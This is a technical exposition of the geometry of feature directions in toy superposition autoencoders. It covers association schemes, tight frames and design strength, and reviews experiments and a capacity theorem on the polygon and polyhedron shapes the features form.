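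Every Gram matrix that is constant on the relations of a symmetric scheme has the form G = w₀E₀ + w₁E₁ + …, with nonnegative weights. The dimension of the space spanned by the directions is the sum of the dimensions of the strata with positive weight. The matrix (5/2)E₂ is also a valid Gram matrix and describes the same regular pentagon with the features in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, so former neighbours are now 144° apart. The choice of stratum is therefore informative when the features have an order of their own, as days of the week do.

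### When overlaps alone define a scheme

In 1977 Delsarte, Goethals and Seidel showed that if a spherical t-design has s different overlaps between distinct points, and t ≥ 2s − 2, then sorting pairs of points by their overlap gives an association scheme with s relations besides R₀. Bannai and Bannai (2008) use the same method to prove a related result in *On antipodal spherical t-designs of degree s with t≥2s-3*.

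Fix two points x and y with overlap γ, and let N(α, β) be the number of points z with x·z = α and z·y = β. We need to show that N depends only on α, β and γ. For whole numbers a and b, summing (x·z)ᵃ(z·y)ᵇ over all points z and grouping the points by their overlaps gives Σ N(α, β)αᵃβᵇ. Each term of the original sum is also a polynomial in z of degree a + b. If a + b ≤ t, the design property makes the sum equal to n times the polynomial's average over the sphere, which depends only on γ. Each such choice of a and b therefore gives a linear equation for the unknown counts.

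The counts with α = 1 or β = 1 are easy to find because only z = x or z = y can contribute. That leaves s² unknowns, and letting a and b run from 0 to s − 1 gives s² independent equations. The highest degree among them is 2s − 2, which explains the condition on t.

The pentagon has s = 2 and strength 4, so it passes. So does every code that meets Cohn and Kumar's test for universal optimality, which requires strength 2s − 1. The cube has s = 3 and strength 3, one short of the required 4. However, Bannai and Bannai proved that strength of at least 2s − 3 is enough for a set that contains the opposite of each of its points, as the cube does, because the counts involving the overlap −1 are then easy to determine too.

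When the theorem applies, the Gram matrix is a multiple of a single projector. *Rationality of the inner products of spherical s-distance t-designs for t≥2s-2, s≥3* (2022) uses this to show that the code's overlaps are all rational if it has at least three different overlaps and lies in three or more dimensions. The only exception is the icosahedron, whose overlaps include ±1/√5.

The converse of the theorem is false. A scheme guarantees very little design strength, so low strength is no evidence against a scheme. Placing the points of a symmetric scheme on a sphere using a single stratum other than V₀ always gives a 2-design, but *Complex spherical designs and codes* (2011) notes that it is a 3-design only if one further parameter of the scheme is zero. The corners of a d-dimensional cube, with pairs sorted by the number of coordinates in which they differ, form a scheme with s = d. The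 theorem would require strength 2d − 2, but the strength is 3 in every dimension from two upwards. Suda (2009), in *On spherical designs obtained from Q-polynomial association schemes*, proved that the strength is at most 8 for a large family of schemes in which both the relations and the strata have a natural order. A shape that uses several strata with unequal weights is not even tight.

### Eight points in space

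The square antiprism shows what a scheme adds to the eigenvalues. It consists of two parallel squares, one turned by 45° relative to the other. Numbering the corners alternately between the squares gives

xₖ = (r cos 45k°, r sin 45k°, (−1)ᵏh), with r² + h² = 1 and k = 0, …, 7.

The overlap of two corners depends only on how many steps apart they are in this numbering. The relations are therefore those of a regular octagon, although the shape is three-dimensional:

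| Steps apart | Pairs | Overlap | At h² = 1/3 | At h² ≈ 0.261 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | r²/√2 − h² | 0.138 | 0.261 |
| 2 | 8 | h² | 0.333 | 0.261 |
| 3 | 8 | −r²/√2 − h² | −0.805 | −0.784 |
| 4 | 4 | h² − r² | −0.333 | −0.478 |

The octagon scheme has five strata, V₀ to V₄, with dimensions 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1. The horizontal coordinates of the antiprism are waves that complete one cycle in eight steps, so they belong to V₁. The vertical coordinate alternates in sign, so it belongs to V₄. The Gram matrix is 4r²E₁ + 8h²E₄, so its nonzero eigenvalues are 4r² (twice) and 8h². These are equal only when h² = 1/3, so only one antiprism is tight.

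The smallest angle between corners is largest when one step and two steps give the same overlap, at h² ≈ 0.261. The closest corners of this antiprism are 74.9° apart. Its eigenvalues are about 2.96, 2.96 and 2.09, so it is not tight. It has design strength 1, while the tight antiprism has strength 3.

The cube is also tight, with strength 3 and the same three eigenvalues of 8/3. Its largest overlap, 1/3, is the same as the tight antiprism's, but its scheme is different. Each corner of the cube has three partners at overlap 1/3, three at −1/3 and one at −1, while each corner of the antiprism has partners at four different overlaps.

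A fourth arrangement shows that the eigenvalues and the scheme together are still not enough. If we use the octagon's V₂ in place of V₁, again with weights of 8/3, the eight features land on the four corners of a regular tetrahedron, two to a corner. The last column of this table adds up the squares of one feature's positive overlaps with the others, which is the interference that remains after ReLU when the bias is zero:

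| Shape | Scheme | Strata used | Weights | Strength | Interference after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cube | cube | one, of dimension 3 | 8/3 | 3 | 0.333 |
| tight antiprism | octagon | V₁ and V₄ | 8/3, 8/3 | 3 | 0.260 |
| widest antiprism | octagon | V₁ and V₄ | 2.96, 2.09 | 1 | 0.273 |
| doubled tetrahedron | octagon | V₂ and V₄ | 8/3, 8/3 | 2 | 1.000 |

A full label for a shape therefore consists of a scheme, the strata it uses and their weights. The doubled tetrahedron has the same eigenvalues as the cube, but a network that stored its features as the doubled tetrahedron could not distinguish two features at the same corner.

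We can also turn the cube into the tight antiprism by rotating its top square through 45°. Each square's contribution to the frame operator doesn't depend on its angle, so every intermediate shape is tight, with eigenvalues of 8/3. Every intermediate shape also has strength 3. The scheme, however, changes abruptly at both ends. At the angles in between, the shape is twisted like a screw, and sorting pairs by overlap no longer gives a scheme. If y is the next corner clockwise from x in the top square, the pairs (x, y) and (y, x) have the same overlap but different triangle counts.

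We can restore the triangle condition by separating clockwise from anticlockwise pairs, which gives a scheme with directed relations. Its matrices don't commute, so it has no strata on which they all act as single numbers. *A census of small Schurian association schemes* (Lansdown, 2022) counts 21 schemes on eight points if directed relations are allowed. Only the twisted shape's scheme among these stops being a scheme when we merge each relation with its reverse. The 24 major and minor chords, under transposition and inversion, are another, larger example.

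### A procedure for a measured Gram matrix

Suppose we have measured n feature directions and scaled them to length 1. To test for a scheme, we can proceed in four steps:

1. Group the entries of the Gram matrix that are equal within some tolerance.
2. Check whether the groups satisfy the triangle condition, and split them where they don't.
3. Replace every entry with the average of its group, and measure how much of the variation among the overlaps is left over.
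4. Repeat the third step with shuffled feature labels, and compare.

The test's second step is necessary even for perfect data. In the widest antiprism, corners one step apart and corners two steps apart have the same overlap, so the first step puts both kinds of pair in one group. Kodalen proves that a matrix generates a whole scheme through entry-by-entry products only if it has a different value on every relation, and the antiprism's Gram matrix does not. The triangle counts differ, because two corners that are two steps apart have one common partner at overlap −0.784, while two corners one step apart have none.

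Weisfeiler–Leman refinement makes all such splits automatically. It starts from any colouring of the pairs. In each round, it gives the pair (x, y) a new colour that encodes its old colour and, for all i and j, the number of points z for which (x, z) has colour i and (z, y) has colour j. It stops when a round splits no colour. *Graph Isomorphism in Quasipolynomial Time* (2015) observes that the colourings at which it stops are exactly the coherent configurations. These satisfy the same triangle condition as association schemes but can have several kinds of points. A coherent configuration with only one kind of point is an association scheme, possibly with directed relations.

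Rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails form a coherent configuration with two kinds of points, since rock has an overlap of −½ with two other points and heads has it with none. Refinement separates the two groups, and each is a scheme by itself. Ivanov and colleagues, who use schemes to classify toy-model shapes, work out both schemes in full.

Computing time is not a serious obstacle for a few thousand features. The fastest known algorithm takes time proportional to n³ log n, according to *The probabilistic Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm* (2021), and *The Classical Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm Stabilizes in $O(n)$ Rounds* (2026) shows that the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to n. To check a proposed grouping without refining it, we can assign a random number to each group and replace every entry in the group with that number, which gives a matrix X. Repeating this with new random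 numbers gives a second matrix Y. The product XY is constant on every group if the grouping satisfies the triangle condition, and almost certainly varies within some group if it doesn't.

The third step also gives the weights. Averaging the Gram matrix over the relations of a symmetric scheme always produces another valid Gram matrix. The weight of stratum Vⱼ is the trace of GEⱼ divided by the dimension of Vⱼ. Measurement error usually gives small positive weights to strata that the true shape doesn't use, so the analyst has to decide which weights count as zero.

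### Why noise defeats an exact test

In a measured Gram matrix, no two overlaps are exactly equal. Eight features have 28 pairs, so an exact comparison puts them in 28 separate groups. Refinement then makes every feature a separate kind of point and every ordered pair a separate relation. *Algebraic Combinatorics in Mathematical Chemistry. Methods and Algorithms. II* (2010) describes the algorithm as accepting any square matrix and returning the smallest coherent algebra that contains it. For a noisy matrix, that is the algebra of all n × n matrices, which is correct but the same for every noisy matrix of that size.

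A tolerance helps only if the errors are much smaller than the gaps between the true overlaps. In the tight antiprism, the smallest gap is about 0.195, between 0.138 and 0.333, so errors of around 0.01 would not matter. But twisting this shape by 1° splits the overlap of 0.138 into 0.130 and 0.146, which are only about 0.016 apart. With errors of 0.01, we could not reliably distinguish the twisted shape from the antiprism, although their exact schemes are different. The label therefore has to mean "an octagon scheme to within the stated tolerance".

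Refinement also magnifies mistakes. If 27 pairs of the antiprism's corners are grouped correctly, but one pair a single step apart is grouped with the pairs two steps apart, those two corners have different numbers of partners in these groups than the other corners do. This distinguishes their neighbours from the remaining corners, and the splitting continues until there are four kinds of points instead of one.

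It is safer to start from a list of candidate schemes, average the measured matrix over each, and compare the fits. As with Storan and colleagues' score for symmetries, a scheme with more relations has more free numbers and fits better by chance. For centred unit vectors, a scheme with s relations besides R₀, laid over the features at random, explains on average

(s − 1) / (n(n − 3)/2)

of the variation among the overlaps. With eight features, that is 10% for the cube scheme and 15% for the octagon scheme.

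These averages are the right comparison only if the order of the features was fixed in advance. The octagon's relations can be laid over eight labelled features in 1,260 different ways, so if eight musical notes fitted the octagon perfectly in their natural order, the fit would be unlikely to be chance. Searching for the order that fits best gives a much higher score, even for the wrong scheme. On the tight antiprism, the best placement of the cube scheme explains 69% of the variation, compared with 100% for the octagon scheme, so a fit of 69% after a search is weak evidence for a cube. Any baseline has to include the same search. If the search covers all orders, the baseline has to come from random directions, because shuffling the features doesn't change the best fit.

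### How long the list of schemes is

With eight features, it is practical to list the candidates. Ten of Lansdown's 21 schemes on eight points are symmetric. For larger numbers, mathematicians have relied on computers. Hanaki and Miyamoto (1999), in *Classification of primitive association schemes with small vertices*, report classifying all schemes with up to 23 points. Their program started from each possible list of how many partners a point has in each relation, and tried to fill in the table of relations. There were 271 such lists for 23 points.

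Their later work and that of others has completed the classification for up to 34 points, and for 38. Lansdown combines these results with a census of the schemes that come from symmetry groups, in which two pairs of points have the same relation exactly when some symmetry takes one pair to the other:

| Points | All schemes | From symmetry groups |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21 | 21 |
| 16 | 222 | 206 |
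| 24 | 750 | 669 |
| 30 | 243 | 228 |
| 31 | 98,307 | 8 |
| 32 | 18,210 | 4,261 |

These totals include schemes with directed relations, so they overstate the number of labels a Gram matrix could need. Nearly all of the 98,307 schemes on 31 points resemble a tournament in which one player of every two beats the other. Overlaps have no direction, so "beats" and "loses to" merge into a single relation, the one found in a simplex, and almost all of these schemes become the same for our purposes.

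But the number of symmetric schemes also grows quickly. The simplest ones beyond the simplex have two relations and are equivalent to strongly regular graphs. McKay and Spence (2001), in *Classification of regular two-graphs on 36 and 38 vertices*, proved that there are exactly 32,548 such graphs with parameters (36, 15, 6, 6). Each graph has 36 points, each point is joined to 15 others, and any two points have six common neighbours, whether or not they are joined. They ran independent searches and counted the complementary graphs, in which joined pairs become unjoined and vice versa. Ihringer (2020), in *Switching for Small Strongly Regular Graphs*, quotes Peter Cameron's contrast between these 32,548 graphs and the single graph with parameters (36, 10, 4, 2).

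All 32,548 graphs have the same intersection numbers and strata of dimensions 1, 15 and 20. In the 15-dimensional stratum, each graph gives 36 unit vectors, with overlap 1/5 between joined points and −1/5 between unjoined points. These vectors form an equiangular tight frame, and all the frames have the same eigenvalues and the same list of overlaps. If we treat a vector and its opposite as the same, many of the frames coincide. Each distinct frame then corresponds to a regular two-graph, a family of graphs that turn into one another when we reverse some of the vectors. McKay and Spence found exactly 227 such families on 36 points, but some contain none of the 32,548 graphs, so there are fewer than 227 distinct frames.

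Most of this variety would make little difference to a network with sparse features. The intersection numbers determine the distribution of readings when one or two features are active, so the 32,548 arrangements can differ in that distribution only when at least three are active at once. A coarse label with only the intersection numbers, strata and weights would be shorter and nearly as useful for predicting interference, but it would not identify which features interfere with each other.

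A scheme is also weak evidence of symmetry in the data. Ihringer started from highly symmetric graphs and repeatedly swapped joined and unjoined pairs around small sets of points, in a way that preserves the parameters. For the parameters (57, 24, 11, 9), this produced 31,490,375 graphs. Each is an association scheme, but 31,489,648 of them have no symmetry, meaning that any rearrangement that moves a point changes at least one relation.

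## Experiments with small autoencoders

Mathematicians can list thousands of association schemes, but when Elhage and colleagues trained the toy autoencoder on identical features, only five shapes kept recurring: opposed pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms. The shapes often changed when later experiments used a different objective, activation function or dataset.

### The sparsity sweep

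The main experiment used 400 features in 30 dimensions. The features were independent, equally important and equally sparse, and the researchers varied only the sparsity. A feature's direction has length close to 1 if the network represents it and close to 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of the squared lengths roughly counts the represented features. Dividing 30 by this count gives the average number of dimensions per feature. As the features became sparser, this average levelled off at 1 and then, over a wide range of sparsity, at ½, rather than falling smoothly. At ½, the network stored 60 features as 30 opposed pairs, each on its own axis.

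To look at features one at a time, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum includes j = i, so Dᵢ is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all the others, and every overlap lowers it. Rescaling all the vectors together changes nothing. For unit vectors, Dᵢ is simply 1 divided by the sum of squared overlaps:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Sum of squared overlaps | Dᵢ |
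|---|---|---|---|---|
| opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| triangle | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 1/4 = 3/2 | 2/3 |
| tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3 | 3/4 |
| pentagon | 5 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 5/2 | 2/5 |
| tight antiprism | 8 | 3 | 1 + 2 × 0.019 + 2 × 0.111 + 2 × 0.648 + 0.111 = 8/3 | 3/8 |

When the researchers plotted Dᵢ for every feature at every sparsity level, the points clustered at these five fractions, and at 0 for features that the network did not represent.

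All five shapes are tight frames, and Ivanov and colleagues show that Dᵢ in a tight frame is always the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. A cube therefore also gives 3/8, although it leaves more interference after ReLU than the antiprism does. With unit vectors and zero bias, the antiprism with the least interference is not quite a tight frame, and its Dᵢ is 0.374 instead of 0.375, a difference too small to see on a plot.

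### Why these fractions, and why separate blocks

When features are so sparse that an input rarely contains two of them, only positive overlaps increase the loss. If a network has no positive overlaps and stores more features than it has dimensions, some group of directions must cancel out when added with suitable positive weights, as the corners of a triangle do. For any direction outside the group, its overlaps with the group's members, added with the same weights, also sum to zero. Since none of these overlaps is positive, all must be zero, so the outside direction is perpendicular to the whole group. The arrangement therefore splits into perpendicular blocks, each with at most one more feature than it has dimensions. The regular blocks of this kind are opposed pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and higher simplices, which accounts for the fractions 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.

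Without positive overlaps, a model can store at most two features per dimension. Opposed pairs reach this limit, and the pentagon (2.5) and the antiprism (2.67) exceed it. Beyond the limit, an extra feature causes errors even when only one feature is active. Storing it still reduces the loss, but by less, so features must be even rarer before this gain outweighs the errors from features occurring together. As features become rarer, the average number of dimensions per feature therefore stays at ½ over a wide range.

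Once there are positive overlaps, the argument no longer proves that the network must split into blocks, but the trained networks split anyway. The best evidence comes from five features in three dimensions. Five electric charges on a sphere settle into a triangle with one point above it and one below. If five features in this arrangement shared their three dimensions equally, each would have Dᵢ = 3/5. The plot has no line at 3/5 but shows points at 2/3 and 1/2 together, as it should if the triangle (three features in two dimensions) and the pair (two features in one dimension) are separate blocks. Elhage and colleagues suggest that large networks build their arrangements from such small blocks, which would explain why a 30-dimensional network contains shapes familiar from three dimensions. They also suggest that splitting helps because features in different blocks never interfere, so fewer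 features can interfere at once.

### How reliable the shapes are

Researchers at Redwood Research and OpenAI reproduced the clustering with their own code, working from a draft of the paper, so a programming error is unlikely to explain it. But training doesn't always reach the same shape. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for two features in one dimension without a bias, and found settings with two separate minima. In larger networks, individual features jump from one fraction to another during training, and the loss drops suddenly when they do. Two of the original researchers later added that the shapes are often cleaner when more features share the space and when training lasts longer.

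Elhage and colleagues expect superposition itself to carry over to real networks, but call the results on geometry and learning dynamics "much more uncertain".

Recent work has more often reused the toy autoencoder for other purposes than re-examined the shapes its features form. For example, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses it to validate a measure of how much superposition a network has, regardless of how the features are arranged.

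*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) describes a much larger version, with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 are active on an average input. In a narrow network, the directions split into two groups, one with lengths of order 1 and the other near zero, although the features are identical. As the researchers widened the network, more features joined the first group until the network represented all of them. The width at which this happens grows as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. Here that is about 265, up to a constant factor. Above this width, the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the width.

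Guo and colleagues predicted both the number of represented features and the loss quite well without assuming any particular shape. They treated interference as random noise and set its size from the Welch bound. Their result suggests that knowing the shape would add little to a prediction of the loss when dozens of features are active at once. The five shapes matter most when very few features are active together. The result doesn't prove that the directions are random, because every tight frame of unit vectors has the same average squared overlap.

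### Unequal and correlated features

In the experiments described so far, the features were interchangeable. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 20 features in five dimensions, each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all features were usually present, the network represented the five most important features in a dimension each and dropped the rest. As features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions in opposed pairs. As sparsity increased further, the most important features also began to share dimensions, and other shapes appeared.

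Unequal sparsity has a similar effect. When one of the five features became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, two opposed pairs with the rare feature left out began to have a lower loss than the stretched pentagon. Training often ended in the worse arrangement, so the researchers had to train each network several times and keep the run with the lowest loss. A single network trained near such a threshold could therefore have either shape.

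Correlations between features affect how their directions are arranged. Features that always occur together take perpendicular directions if there is room. If there isn't, they sit side by side, and with still less room they merge into one direction. Features that never occur together tend to take opposite directions. One experiment placed six features in three dimensions, in two groups of three that always occurred together. The network usually arranged them as an octahedron, which has three pairs of opposite directions, with one feature from each group in every pair. Independent features can also form an octahedron, so the correlations here affect which features are opposite each other but can't be identified from the shape alone.

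### A different objective

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, gave a similar network a different task. Instead of reconstructing every feature, it has to compute a single number, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares its input, and vᵢ is the importance of feature i. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

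(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here k is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴, which rises as features become sparser. The first sum rewards giving each feature the right length, and the second penalises overlap. Because the overlaps are squared, their signs make no difference, so two opposed features incur the same penalty as two that point the same way. In the ReLU autoencoder, opposed features interfere with each other only when both are active.

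For this task, the loss depends only on the lengths and on Dᵢ, which Scherlis and colleagues call capacity. In the best network, slightly more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for any feature that shares dimensions. If k is at most 3, the benefit of extra capacity never falls as a feature gets more of it, so each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing. If k is above 3, sharing dimensions can reduce the loss.

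Suppose six features share three dimensions and each is active 5% of the time, with values spread evenly around zero. Then k is 36. If five of the features have importance 1, the formulas predict that the sixth gets its own dimension when its importance is above 2.30 and isn't represented at all when its importance is below 0.09. Between these two thresholds, its capacity rises smoothly with its importance, with no plateau at ½.

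When all six features are equally important, the best solution gives each the same length and a capacity of ½. Any tight frame of six equal-length vectors in three dimensions does this. The octahedron is one, but there is also a four-parameter family of irregular frames, most of which don't split into blocks. The trained networks had one large block, apart from features that weren't represented or had their own dimension. The objective seems to leave the shape undetermined rather than favor large blocks.

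Scherlis and colleagues offer a reason why the autoencoder tends to learn small blocks. Within a block, a feature's capacity determines its length relative to the others. This constraint suits the quadratic objective but may be too restrictive for the autoencoder. Separate blocks can be rescaled independently, so the feature lengths are less constrained.

### Polygons as stages of training

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, returned to the ReLU autoencoder and simplified the data until exactly one feature is active on each input. For networks with two dimensions, they proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, meaning that the loss has zero slope there and training can stall. With six features to store, three of these compare as follows:

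| Shape | Features stored | Length | Bias | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| square | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.111 |
| pentagon | 5 | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.069 |
| hexagon | 6 | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.048 |

Leaving a feature out adds 1/18, or about 0.056, to the loss, so storing the fourth feature reduces it by that much. Storing the fifth reduces it by 0.042 and the sixth by 0.021. In the hexagon, the negative bias that suppresses false readings also erases any true signal weaker than about 0.35, and the longer vectors partly make up for this.

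When the researchers started training near a square, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly, in some runs as the square turned into a pentagon. They never saw a pentagon turn into a hexagon, even though the hexagon has the lower loss.

They also sampled from the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over all settings of the weights given a set of training examples. With few examples, the posterior gives more probability to shapes that leave more parameters free, even if their loss is higher. The hexagon fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free, and it overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples, close to the theory's prediction of 600. The two methods therefore produced different shapes, a hexagon and a pentagon, from the same data and loss.

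To count these shapes automatically, Chen and colleagues labelled each one by the number of corners on the outline of the directions. This simple rule tolerates noise, so a stretched pentagon still counts as a pentagon. They warn that their procedure makes some mistakes. However, a stricter test would reject some irregular arrangements that have exactly the same loss as the regular ones. In the pentagon, for instance, the sixth feature can point in any direction as long as it is short enough.

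### Words from real text

The experiments above all used artificial features. Prieto and colleagues instead trained the same ReLU autoencoder on text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out function words, and recorded which of them occurred in each stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave about 1.6 million training inputs, each a list of 10,000 ones and zeros. The features are known exactly, as in the toy experiments, but their correlations come from real text. The main results also held on a second collection, OpenWebText.

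Correlated words can help to reconstruct one another. If two words always occur together, the network can give both the same direction, with length 1/√2. When they occur, each word's reading is ½ from its own signal plus ½ from the other word's, for a total of exactly 1. Two perpendicular unit vectors would reconstruct the words equally well, but would use two dimensions instead of one and twice the total squared weight.

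The same thing happens on a larger scale if the data vary in only m independent directions. A linear autoencoder with m dimensions then reconstructs the data perfectly, because the interference on feature i supplies exactly the missing part of the signal, (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ. The squared lengths ‖Wᵢ‖² add up to m, whereas filtering out interference with ReLU requires a squared length of about 1 for every feature. Narrow layers and weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) therefore favour the linear solution.

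With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay. The researchers displayed the clusters with UMAP, a method that flattens many dimensions into two and can exaggerate separations. The change in clustering across these settings is therefore better evidence than any single picture.

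In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the two main axes of variation among the twelve month directions showed the same ring as the months' co-occurrences in the text. The direction for "Christmas" pointed the same way as those of the months it occurs with. "December" therefore raised the reading for "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together almost cancelled. A decoder without ReLU explained 98% of the variance of the months, so the network didn't need to filter their interference.

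Other words relied on both mechanisms. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but on real text the network explained more than half of the word's variance. In 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. When similar words appeared without it, the negative bias and ReLU suppressed the false reading.

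One network can therefore contain several kinds of geometry. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if a decoder explained at least half of its variance. A linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. Presumably neither decoder recovered the remaining 5,405 words. As the researchers widened the network, the months became perpendicular to one another, while the first ten Roman numerals kept an ordered structure.

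Ordered shapes can also arise without correlated features. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using 1,000 cities. No pair appeared twice, so the data contained no correlations between cities. The network's representations of the cities still formed a map. Linear probes explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of cities held out from fitting. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the two coordinate directions, and to 22% when they removed them. The network had learned two features, longitude and latitude, and the cities were values of these features. If we treated each city as a feature, the Gram matrix we classified would describe a map of the United States. The circles in networks trained on modular addition arise in a similar way.

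### Loss, activation function and data

A few of these experiments change only one part of the setup. The clearest comparison for the activation function uses the twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder without ReLU on the same data, and its directions still followed the circle with six to ten dimensions, where the ReLU version had formed opposed pairs, so ReLU is responsible for the pairs. With fewer dimensions, ReLU made little difference to the shape.

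When Elhage and colleagues added a second ReLU to the hidden layer, the features lined up with individual neurons or small sets of neurons. Rotating the feature directions can then change the network's output, but it doesn't change their Gram matrix, so the Gram matrix omits information that the output depends on.

ReLU alone doesn't produce the pairs, though. Scherlis and colleagues tried squaring, ReLU and GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) in their own task. They got similar results with all three, without the large region near ½ that they found for the autoencoder. The autoencoder's loss scores each feature separately, while the loss in their task scores only the sum. This difference seems to matter more than the choice among the three functions.

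The five shapes thus depend on ReLU, on a loss that scores every feature, and on data whose features are sparse, nearly identical and independent. Features in real text are not independent, and their correlations influence the geometry much more. The survey by Shi and colleagues similarly advises interpreting a shape together with the objective and the statistics of the features. Even these may not be enough to predict the shape, since training can stop at a pentagon when a hexagon would be better.

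## What has been proved about the small autoencoders

Experiments can show that a shape recurs, but not that training had to produce it. Only Ivanov and colleagues have directly tried to prove anything about the shapes in the toy autoencoder. They measured how much of its capacity a trained network uses, proved what follows when a network uses all of it, and connected the result to association schemes. The central theorem is correct, and the measurement supports it over much of the range tested. The connection to association schemes is weaker and doesn't yield a list of shapes.

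### What full capacity implies

The total capacity that a network uses is the sum of the dimensionalities Dᵢ over all features. To see why it can never exceed the number of dimensions d, write F for the frame operator WWᵀ. The sum of squared overlaps in the definition of Dᵢ equals WᵢᵀFWᵢ, so

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / (WᵢᵀFWᵢ).

The proof compares Dᵢ with another quantity, the leverage ℓᵢ = WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ. (If the features span only part of the space, F⁻¹ is the inverse on that part, and the rank of W replaces d.)

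1. The leverages always add up to d, because their sum is the trace of F⁻¹ Σᵢ WᵢWᵢᵀ = F⁻¹F = I.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their squared lengths. The vectors F^½Wᵢ and F^(−½)Wᵢ have inner product ‖Wᵢ‖², so ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ ≤ (WᵢᵀFWᵢ)(WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ). This means that Dᵢ ≤ ℓᵢ.
3. If the Dᵢ add up to d, no feature can fall short of its leverage, so Dᵢ = ℓᵢ for every feature. Equality in Cauchy–Schwarz requires the two vectors to be parallel, which here means FWᵢ = λWᵢ for some number λ. Every feature is then an eigenvector of F.
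4. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are perpendicular. The features therefore split into perpendicular groups, one for each eigenvalue, and each group is a tight frame in its own subspace.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the features' dimensionalities add up to the full three dimensions, since 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, and the features split into one group with eigenvalue 3/2 and another with eigenvalue 2. For two unit vectors at 60° in a plane, the total is only 1.6, less than the plane's two dimensions. Each vector has leverage 1 but a dimensionality of 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8, and neither is an eigenvector.

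Scherlis and colleagues had proved the same decomposition in 2022. They also proved that if the vectors can have different lengths, any list of numbers between 0 and 1 that adds up to d is the list of dimensionalities of some tight frame. For example, three features in a plane could have dimensionalities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Full capacity therefore doesn't explain why the measured values cluster at fractions such as 1/2 and 2/3.

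The groups in the theorem can also be much larger than the blocks that Elhage and colleagues saw. In their arrangement of 30 opposed pairs, every pair has eigenvalue 2, so F is twice the identity and the theorem puts all 60 features in a single group. Irregular tight frames of 60 unit vectors, which typically have 841 free parameters, have the same frame operator, so the pairs can be identified only from the Gram matrix.

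### How full the trained networks are

Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy autoencoders on 1,024 equally important and equally sparse features to test whether trained networks fill their capacity. They combined 32 widths from 16 to 512 dimensions with 50 levels of sparsity from 0 to 0.99, and ran each combination twice. The dimensionalities added up to nearly d throughout. The total fell slightly short at high sparsity, where a few features spread over several eigenvalues.

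They compared the total with its upper limit, but random directions can also come close to that limit. The squared overlap of two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages 1/d. A feature among n random ones therefore has a dimensionality of about 1/(1 + (n − 1)/d), and all n together fill a fraction of about

n / (n + d − 1)

of the capacity. For 1,024 features this gives:

| Dimensions | Features per dimension | Capacity filled by random directions |
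|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 99% |
| 64 | 16 | 94% |
| 128 | 8 | 89% |
| 256 | 4 | 80% |
| 512 | 2 | 67% |

At 7 of the 32 widths, random directions would fill more than 90%. In the wider networks, training does cause the near-saturation. But 512 dimensions have room for all 1,024 features as opposed pairs, the simplest of the five shapes, so those pairs would be enough to explain it there.

This baseline assumes that a network represents every feature. If a network with 16 dimensions represented only 32 features and the vectors for the rest had almost zero length, the right comparison would be 32 random directions, which fill 68%. A fairer baseline would keep the length of every trained vector and randomise only its direction.

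Saturation is also unsurprising at low sparsity, because a network trained on dense features gives each feature it represents its own dimension and so fills its capacity exactly without superposition. The 50 sparsity levels are evenly spaced, so only five are above 0.9, and even at the highest level an average input contains about ten active features. The sweep therefore has few runs in the very sparse regime, where the more complicated shapes should appear and where the deviations from full capacity occur.

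A second test checked the prediction that, within a group, Dᵢ is proportional to the feature's squared length, with slope 1/λ. The trained networks fit this line well, especially at low sparsity. The test has the same weakness at small widths, where random vectors of varying length would also fall near such a line.

### Nearly full is not full

The theorem requires exact saturation, which no trained network reaches, so Ivanov and colleagues also bound what can happen near saturation. They define a feature's slack as 1 − Dᵢ/ℓᵢ. If a network fills 99% of its capacity, features with a slack of at least 10% can hold at most 10% of the total leverage. If a feature is spread only over eigenvalues within a fraction ω of some central value, its slack is at most ω².

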